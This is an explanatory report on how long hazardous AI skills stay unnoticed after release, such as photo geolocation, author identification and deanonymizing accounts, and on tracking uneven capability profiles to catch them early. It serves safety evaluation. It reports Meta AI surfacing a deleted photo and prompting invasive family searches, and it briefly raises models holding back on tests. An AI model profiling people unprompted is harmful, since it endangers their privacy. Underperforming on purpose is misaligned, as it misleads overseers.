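In *Not Where You Think*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested models on a harder set of 525 outdoor photographs from around the world, without famous landmarks or other direct clues to the location. Gemini 3 Flash placed 25.7% of them within a kilometer of the correct location and GPT-5-mini placed 17.0%, for less than 20 cents per picture. Neither was the strongest model available. General features such as climate and vegetation mostly revealed the region, while small local details revealed the precise place.

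### Three cases from 2026

The journalist Kelsey Piper runs a set of private tests on each new AI model. On April 17, 2026, just after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, she announced that the model had passed one of them by naming her as the author of 125 words from an unpublished column. SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026) reproduces her post. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, Piper writes that the model also identified her from a school progress report, a film review, a fantasy novel and an essay she wrote 15 years earlier. She got the same result on a friend's computer and through Anthropic's programming interface, so her account details were probably not the source.

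One reader suggested that the model might associate this guessing game with Piper because she has played it before. Replications with other writers weaken that explanation. According to Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026), the journalist Tom Chivers repeated the result with a passage from his 2019 book, though the model could have seen that book in training. A little-known blogger got similar results in *Claude knows who you are*.

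The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had failed Piper's film review test, so this part of the skill may have been new. However, ChatGPT also recognized her from the review and the old essay. The pseudonymous researcher janus had earlier tested GPT-4's base version, the model before OpenAI trained it as an assistant. The model gave about 92% probability to the true author of one forum comment and 6% to the true author of another. So a model from 2023 already had a weaker form of the skill, but most people could not use that version. Desai and colleagues published the first large measurements on current models in November 2026, seven months after Piper's post. They found, for example, that Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer of 78% of reviews for *Nature* journals that appeared after its training ended.

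In other cases it is harder to say which model first had the skill. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reported in February that AI agents with internet access could find the real people behind pseudonymous Hacker News accounts, with few false matches. The same work would take a human investigator hours. The skill depends on combining a model with web search and software for comparing profiles, so the model's release date alone is a poor starting point for measuring the time to discovery.

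The third case came from a product feature. After a mother shared a video of herself singing with her daughter, Meta AI began suggesting that she look into information about her own family, according to Harrison Dupré's *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information* (2026). She said the assistant had also shown her a deleted photograph and pieced together her location, and Meta said it had resolved the issue, according to Tech Times UK's *Are You F\*\*\*ing Kidding Me?* (2026). The case rests mainly on one user's account. Combining scattered posts into a profile was not a new skill, but an assistant that suggests the search can introduce it to people who would never have thought of it.

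| Skill | Model that drew attention | First public report or wide notice | Apparent lag | Evidence that older models had it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring personal facts from posts | GPT-4, March 2023 | October 2023 | 7 months | Indirect, because weaker models could do it |
| Locating photographs | o3, April 16, 2025 | By April 18, 2025 | 2 days | Strong, from GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o |
| Naming the author of a short text | Claude Opus 4.7, April 2026 | April 17, 2026 | Days | Partial, from GPT-4's base version |
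| Finding the person behind an account | AI agents with web access | February 2026 | Unknown | Not established |
| Assembling facts about a family | Meta AI | By September 9, 2026 | Unknown | Strong for profiling in general |

### Why the average of known lags misleads

Every skill in the table is one that somebody found. Suppose that a model has ten hidden hazardous skills, and that users report five of them after 1, 2, 6, 7 and 19 months. The other five are still unreported after 24 months. The average of the known lags is

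(1 + 2 + 6 + 7 + 19) / 5 = 7 months

This figure alone could mislead a developer into expecting a year of close monitoring to reveal nearly everything. Users had found only four of the ten skills after a year. The median lag over all ten, the time by which half had been found, is 19 months.

Nobody can calculate the average over all ten, because five of the lags have not ended. If all five ended at month 24, the average would be

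(35 + 5 × 24) / 10 = 15.5 months

so the true average must be higher. With a further assumption, that each hidden skill has the same constant chance of discovery every month, the data give an estimate. The ten skills went undiscovered for a combined 155 months and produced five discoveries, or one for every 31 months of waiting. The estimated average lag is therefore 31 months, more than four times the first figure. Even this is probably too low, since people tend to find the easy skills first and the remaining ones are harder.

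Statisticians call the unfinished lags censored and have standard methods for including them, but those methods require the number of unfinished cases. The example assumes there are five. A real researcher would see only the five reports and could not distinguish a skill that nobody has reported from one that does not exist. The five reports are therefore consistent with very different medians.

| Hidden skills in total | Still unreported after 24 months | Time by which half were found |
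|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 6 months |
| 8 | 3 | 7 months |
| 10 | 5 | 19 months |
| 20 | 15 | More than 24 months |

Capture and recapture can help to estimate the total, but the result is often a minimum.

### A comparison with drug safety

Medicine has a longer record of finding hazards after release. Downing and colleagues (2017) found that about a third of the new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2001 and 2010 later needed a significant safety action, according to the summary in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*. The most common action was a boxed warning, the FDA's most prominent warning on a drug's label. The same review cites an older study in which half of new boxed warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction. That study estimated that a drug had a 20% chance of getting a new boxed warning or being withdrawn over 25 years.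 Thorough testing before release can therefore miss serious problems that emerge only after years of ordinary use.

Faster approval seems to leave more safety problems to find after release. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs approved between 2011 and 2020, of which 36 (69%) later had a safety action. The median time to the first action was 2.2 years, and a quarter of the times were above 3.8 years. If that median covers only the 36 drugs with an action, it has the same flaw as the seven-month average. The median over all 52 drugs would then be close to 3.8 years, because half of 52 is 26 and the 26th of the 36 actions would have come shortly before 3.8 years.

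Drug researchers can make this correction because they know how many drugs the FDA approved. AI researchers can count models, but they can't count the hidden skills in each one. A drug's first safety action likewise doesn't show how many other problems the drug has.

The comparison also fails in other ways. A drug usually harms the patient who takes it, and that patient may see a doctor who can report the problem, but the victim of a hazardous skill may never learn that anyone used a model. Unlike a pill, a model can gain abilities after release when its developer adds web search or users find better prompts. The FDA can also require companies to run studies after approval, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*, while AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether to study an off-list skill after release.

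The recorded events also differ. A safety action follows an official review of the evidence, whereas a user can report a model's skill by posting a screenshot. So the time to a boxed warning is closer to the time until a developer responds than to the discovery lag.

### Are lags getting shorter?

The apparent lags fell from seven months in 2023 to a few days in 2025 and 2026. Part of this change may be real, because more people now use AI models and some, like Piper, test each release for particular skills, so they can quickly find a skill they have already thought of. But two of the short lags are much longer when measured from the release of older models. Precise photo location took about 17 months from GPT-4 Turbo to widespread attention, and author recognition took about three years from GPT-4's base version.

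Recent models also have short known lags because little time has passed since their release. Suppose that discovery is equally likely in each of the first 24 months after release, whenever a model comes out. For a model released two years ago, the average known lag is 12.5 months. For a model released six months ago, researchers can have seen only lags of one to six months, which average 3.5. The average lag would appear to have fallen by almost three-quarters, although discovery had not become any faster.

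A fairer comparison would count only the skills that people reported within a fixed period after each release, such as six months. This removes the arithmetical effect, but a count that still rose could mean either faster discovery or more skills to discover. Researchers could partly separate the two by testing each newly reported skill on older models while those models remain available. The *Singapore Consensus* recommends updating forecasts of AI's effects with findings from field tests and usage data. A public register listing all four dates for each case and the oldest model known to have the skill would supply some of those findings.

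So far, the evidence shows only that people quickly notice when a popular model becomes clearly better at something they already test. It does not show that they notice unfamiliar skills any sooner than they did in 2023.

### What a lag costs when weights are public

Suppose a developer runs a model on its own computers, and people use one of the model's skills harmfully 100 times a month. If the first report comes seven months after release and the developer needs two more months to stop the abuse, there will be 900 harmful uses. If the first report came one month after release, 600 of those uses would be prevented.

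If anyone can download the model's weights, the developer cannot stop the abuse. At the same rate, there would be 3,600 harmful uses over three years, whether the first report came in the first month or the thirtieth. An earlier report would help only if it led potential victims to protect themselves or platforms to change what they publish. Shi and colleagues, for example, built a tool that edits the most revealing details in a photograph before its owner posts it. With these edits, Gemini 3 Flash placed 3.8% of photographs within a kilometer of the correct location, down from 25.7%. This defense works no matter who runs the model, but it can't protect pictures that strangers have already copied.

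Downloadable models have had these skills for some time. Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, could already infer many personal facts from posts, and by August 2025 Qwen 2.5 was placing more than a third of the social-media-like photographs within a kilometer. Both were less accurate than the best hosted models, so a discovery in a hosted model can give early warning. If downloadable models reach the same level of skill six months after the hosted model's release, discovering the skill two months after that release leaves four months to prepare. If discovery takes 19 months, the skill will already have been in downloadable models for 13 months.

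## Tracking uneven capability profiles

A developer could discover hazardous skills sooner by scoring every new model on the same long list of skills and checking which ones improved more than the model did overall. Models' abilities are uneven, a pattern known as the jagged frontier, so a capability profile has peaks as well as gaps. An unexpected peak is a reason to look closer, even if nobody has yet thought of a harmful use for the skill.

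### A record of skills across versions

Keeping such a record takes four steps:

1. Choose the skills, including some that no safety framework lists, and write a fixed test for each.
2. Score every model, old and new, with the same prompts and tools.
3. Measure each model's overall ability on a separate set of broad benchmarks, and use the older models to work out what score a model of that ability should get on each skill.
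4. Subtract the predicted score from the actual one, and examine the skills that are far above prediction.

In this invented example, a developer tracks four skills across three models whose overall ability is 40, 50 and 60.

| Skill | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3, predicted | Model 3, actual | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring facts from posts | 42 | 51 | 60 | 61 | +1 |
| Locating photographs | 20 | 26 | 32 | 55 | +23 |
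| Matching accounts | 30 | 38 | 46 | 44 | −2 |
| Persuading in conversation | 35 | 42 | 49 | 52 | +3 |

Each prediction extends the line through the first two models. The score for locating photographs rose by 6 points while overall ability rose by 10, so the next 10 points of ability should bring another 6:

26 + (26 − 20) / (50 − 40) × (60 − 50) = 32

Model 3 scored 55. Its overall ability shows only an ordinary upgrade, because it gained the same 10 points as Model 2 had.

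How seriously to take the gap depends on the size of the tests. All three scores vary by chance, and with 400 questions per test this gives the gap a standard deviation of about 5 points, so a gap of 23 points is more than four standard deviations. With only 100 questions per test, the standard deviation is about 11 points, and a developer tracking 100 skills would see a gap this large by chance once or twice per release.

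The developer's next step would be to repeat the test with new questions, in case the model saw the old ones in training, and to check that nobody had changed the tools or the scoring. If the score is still far above prediction, the developer needs a threat model for the skill. The developer should also investigate a score far below prediction, since the model may be refusing or holding back.

A large gap between predicted and actual scores shows only that a score is surprising. Model 3's skill at inferring facts from posts is almost exactly on trend but might still be good enough to do serious harm. The record therefore needs a danger level for each skill as well as a prediction.

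Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, made this kind of prediction from real scores. Most of them work at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. They gave each model a single ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, and fitted the formula

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The curve flattens near 0% and 100%, whereas a straight line like the one in the example would eventually predict scores outside that range. The data covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but included only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible total. The predictions accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in actual scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40.

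Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software. On GeoBench, which tests how well models identify where photographs were taken, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues treat these exceptions as weak evidence that companies optimize their models for different things. The GeoBench results also show that a public dataset can reveal uneven progress in a skill that would help a stalker.

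Ho and colleagues also tried to detect sudden accelerations in overall ability. On simulated data with no acceleration, their method raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, so they recommend using it only as a reason to investigate further. A record of individual skills has less data on each skill, so its alarms should also lead to a second test before anyone acts on them.

### How much one general factor explains

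If overall ability predicts nearly every score, a developer can estimate most hazardous skills from a general benchmark. Otherwise, each skill needs its own test. Researchers have studied this with factor analysis and a related method, principal component analysis. Both reduce a table of models' test scores to a few underlying quantities that account for most of the differences between models. The usual measure is the share of variance each quantity explains.

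In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analyzed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension (33% of the variance), predicting the next piece of text (31%) and reasoning (17%). The statistical fit was poor, as they expected with so few models. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at text prediction, and Burnell and colleagues warn that improving one ability might impair another.

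Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found one general factor that explained 65.6% of the variance across 12 tests. A single factor did not fit well enough, so they also kept a weaker second factor. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Burnell and colleagues used a method that lets factors overlap, and their three factors had correlations between 0.22 and 0.51. Part of what Ilić and Gignac count as general ability is therefore spread over those three factors.

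Most later analyses found one dominant factor. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used benchmarks created since 2023. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed widely used benchmarks, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) analyzed the WILD dataset. *AGC-Bench* (2026) covers only creative tasks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) followed models released between 2019 and 2025.

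| Study | Data | Variance explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models, 27 tasks | 33% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | 65.6% |
| Epoch AI | Models with at least eight scores | About half |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* | WILD dataset | Almost 70% |
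| *AGC-Bench* | 83 models, six areas of creativity | 81.5% |
| Krakauer | 19 models, five benchmarks | 90% |

Each study's percentage depends partly on its design. Later models are better than early ones at almost everything, so a sample spanning several years will show a strong general factor even if the skills have little to do with each other. When Krakauer removed each benchmark's trend over time, the figure fell from 90% to 77%. *AGC-Bench* averages dozens of datasets into six area scores before the analysis, which hides differences between individual skills.

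The choice of benchmarks also affects how uneven models' capabilities appear. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks of the same type, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different types. Krakauer calculated the effective number of dimensions in the scores, which is 1 if a single factor explains everything. On four older benchmarks, this number stayed at about 1.1 as new models arrived. When Krakauer added GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the number was 1.3 before models trained to reason at length arrived and 1.9 afterward.

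Krakauer reports that the largest factor explained 92% of the variance among models from 2023 and early 2024, and 64% among those released from September 2024 onward. This could mean that models are becoming more specialized, but the later group has only four models. Four models can differ along at most three dimensions, so the largest factor would explain at least a third of the variance regardless of their scores. Krakauer acknowledges that there is too little data to confirm a second factor.

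After removing the general factor, Krakauer found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24. That average is weak evidence of specialization, because it must be close to −0.25 when five tests have about equal weight. But competition mathematics was still positively correlated with the hard science questions, and school arithmetic with coding. If hazardous skills also form such groups, testing one skill could give early warning about the others in its group.

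*DEPART* (2026), a study of models in many languages, provides some of the clearest evidence against relying on one score. On its language understanding tests, differences between models accounted for 66.7% of the variance, so a model that was strong on one test was usually strong on the others. On its reasoning benchmarks, the pairing of model and benchmark accounted for 46.3% of the variance. A model's score on one of these benchmarks typically differed by about 12 points from what its average suggested, while the models' averages differed by only about 6 points.

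Even a dominant factor leaves room for dangerous exceptions. The typical error in predicting a score from overall ability is the standard deviation of the scores multiplied by the square root of the unexplained share. If models' scores on a skill have a standard deviation of 20 points and the general factor explains 75% of the variance, the error is

20 × √(1 − 0.75) = 10 points

The typical prediction error would be about 6 points if overall ability explained 90% of the variation in scores, and 14 points if it explained 50%. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, about 2% of a model's scores would be more than 20 points above prediction. Overall ability would then predict most skills well, but not the few that the developer most needs to find.

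*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible reasons the factor is so strong. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer that improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the skills are separate and rise together only because companies work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

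The second factor in Epoch AI's data is slight evidence for the contingent world. Models that score high on it tend to be good at working as agents on a computer and bad at vision and difficult mathematics, and the five highest scorers were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and that effort seems not to have carried over to mathematics. But the factor was only borderline statistically significant.

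Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks that developers have not trained them for, to see whether the scores still follow general ability. Hazardous skills outside the listed domains are good candidates, since companies have little reason to train a model to find strangers, for example. In Anthropic's location tests, Claude Opus 5 was almost as good as the Mythos models at estimating where people lived from their posts, but its median error on photographs was four or five times theirs. This suggests that models can perform similarly on one skill a stalker might use and very differently on another, though the tests covered only a few models.

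Current evidence supports using a model's overall ability to make a first guess at its hazardous skills, but not as a substitute for testing them. None of these factor analyses focused on privacy or fraud, so nobody has shown that the general factor predicts those skills as well as it predicts mathematics.

### Rating tasks by the abilities they demand

Factor analysis explains variance in models' scores, so it can find only abilities on which models differ. It will miss a skill that every model in the sample has, or that none has. The ADeLe Team, who propose an alternative, add that the factors change whenever new models join the sample. They also argue that models cannot have only one to three underlying abilities and still be jagged. That goes too far, because a factor that explains three-quarters of the variance leaves enough unexplained for models to be unusually strong at particular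 skills.

*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) rates tasks by the abilities they demand, using 18 scales defined in advance. The scales include logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and understanding other people's minds. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on every scale, from 0 for a question that doesn't need the ability to 5 or more for one that demands a very high level. As a rule of thumb, about a tenth as many people can answer a question one level higher. On a sample of the questions, GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with those of five of the researchers.

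Zhou and colleagues then gave the questions to 15 models. For each scale, they plotted how often each model was right at each level of demand, and defined its ability as the level at which it would be right half the time. Llama 3.1 405B answered 62% of one set of natural science questions correctly and had an ability of 4.3. Filling the set with copies of its hardest questions would lower the model's accuracy to below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. Ability scores therefore stay comparable when testers change the mix of questions, which is necessary for tracking models over many years.

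To predict whether a model will succeed at a task, a tester compares the model's abilities with the task's demands. On four scales, for example, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 will probably fail a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the task needs much more of the second ability than the model has. In practice, Zhou and colleagues trained a small program for each model to predict from a question's ratings whether the model would answer correctly.

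They measured the program's accuracy by how often it gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1.

| Questions to predict | Score | Average error in the predicted chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 point |
| Questions from unseen tasks | 0.81 | 2 points |
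| Questions from unseen benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 points |

A language model that Zhou and colleagues trained on the text of the questions scored 0.79 on unseen tasks, so the ratings have a modest advantage there. The ratings also take much less compute to use, and people can understand the reasons for a prediction based on them.

A developer could rate a hazardous task the same way before testing it. For example, finding a writer's home town from forum posts demands everyday knowledge, attention to small clues and some understanding of other people. The developer could then see which models probably meet all these demands. For a task unlike any in the original set, the most relevant score is 0.75, which means the program would put about one pair in four in the wrong order.

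The scales may also reveal gains that nobody was looking for. Models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1, were clearly better at logic and mathematics, as expected, but they had also improved at understanding people's minds, which Zhou and colleagues call perhaps surprising. That ability could help a fraudster keep a victim's trust, and a developer that tracked only mathematics and coding would have missed the gain.

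Still, none of the 18 scales directly concerns privacy or fraud. In the 2025 preprint of the study, the researchers note that most of the benchmarks they used don't require understanding other people, so their measurements on that scale rest on relatively few questions. They also excluded tasks with long answers, which leaves out anything like a scam conversation, and dropped questions that GPT-4o failed to rate, in some cases because OpenAI's moderation filters had flagged them. These exclusions make hazardous tasks especially likely to be missing.

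Zhou and colleagues suggest that red teams use a profile to find a model's weaknesses and write prompts that target them. Testers looking for hazardous skills should instead start with tasks that rely on the model's strongest abilities.

### Public trackers and what they leave out

The best-known public record of general ability is Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, now compiled from 41 benchmarks. It builds on a selection by Ho and colleagues, who say their selection probably leans toward mathematics and reasoning. Of the index's benchmarks, GeoBench comes closest to testing a privacy skill. The ADeLe Team describe several other profiles, including one from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, in which experts assign the levels instead of calculating them from test results. Google DeepMind proposed another in March 2026. These profiles describe broad mental abilities, so they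 would not show whether a new model had become better at profiling tenants or running a romance scam.

Most of the tests needed for a privacy tracker already exist, including SynthPAI's invented comments and Anthropic's location tests, but nobody appears to publish results from the same tests for every major release. A fraud tracker would be harder to build because the most convincing measurements need volunteers, and running a new trial for each model would be slow and expensive.

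Once models score close to 100% on a benchmark, their scores also can't rise much, even if the skill improves a lot. GPT-5 already inferred 97.5% of the occupations in SynthPAI using AutoProfiler, so a better model could gain at most 2.5 percentage points. Testers would need to add harder cases, such as people who reveal much less about themselves, while keeping enough of the old questions to compare new models with earlier ones.

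How uneven a model's capabilities look depends on which benchmarks are chosen. In an index made mostly of coding tests, a model that is strong at coding would look ordinary at coding and weak at everything else. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would effectively double its weight, even though the models hadn't changed. A tracker can reduce this problem by recalculating the gaps with several sets of benchmarks and trusting the gaps that persist.

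A test's name can also mislead. Zhou and colleagues compared what 20 benchmarks were said to measure with the abilities needed to answer their questions, and none matched well. MedCalcBench, meant to test medical calculation, mainly measured whether a model could find the relevant details in a long text. A jump in scores on a test of profiling people could likewise come from better reading of long documents. The jump would still be worth knowing about, because better reading would probably help with many other kinds of search.

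Testers can notice an unexpected score only on skills they measure. Broad automated search can suggest new tasks to track, but testers need older models' scores on a task to predict the newest model's score and notice a deviation. When they add a task, they should immediately run it on every older model still available.

Finally, a score is weak evidence of what a person could do with the skill. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington research institute CSIS, a capability becomes dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. The guide warns that models become more dangerous unevenly across domains, and that the same model poses very different risks when used by a novice than by an organization that already has staff and equipment. In the invented example, the jump in working out where photographs were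 taken would greatly help a stalker who has only a picture of someone's street, but not one who already knows the address.
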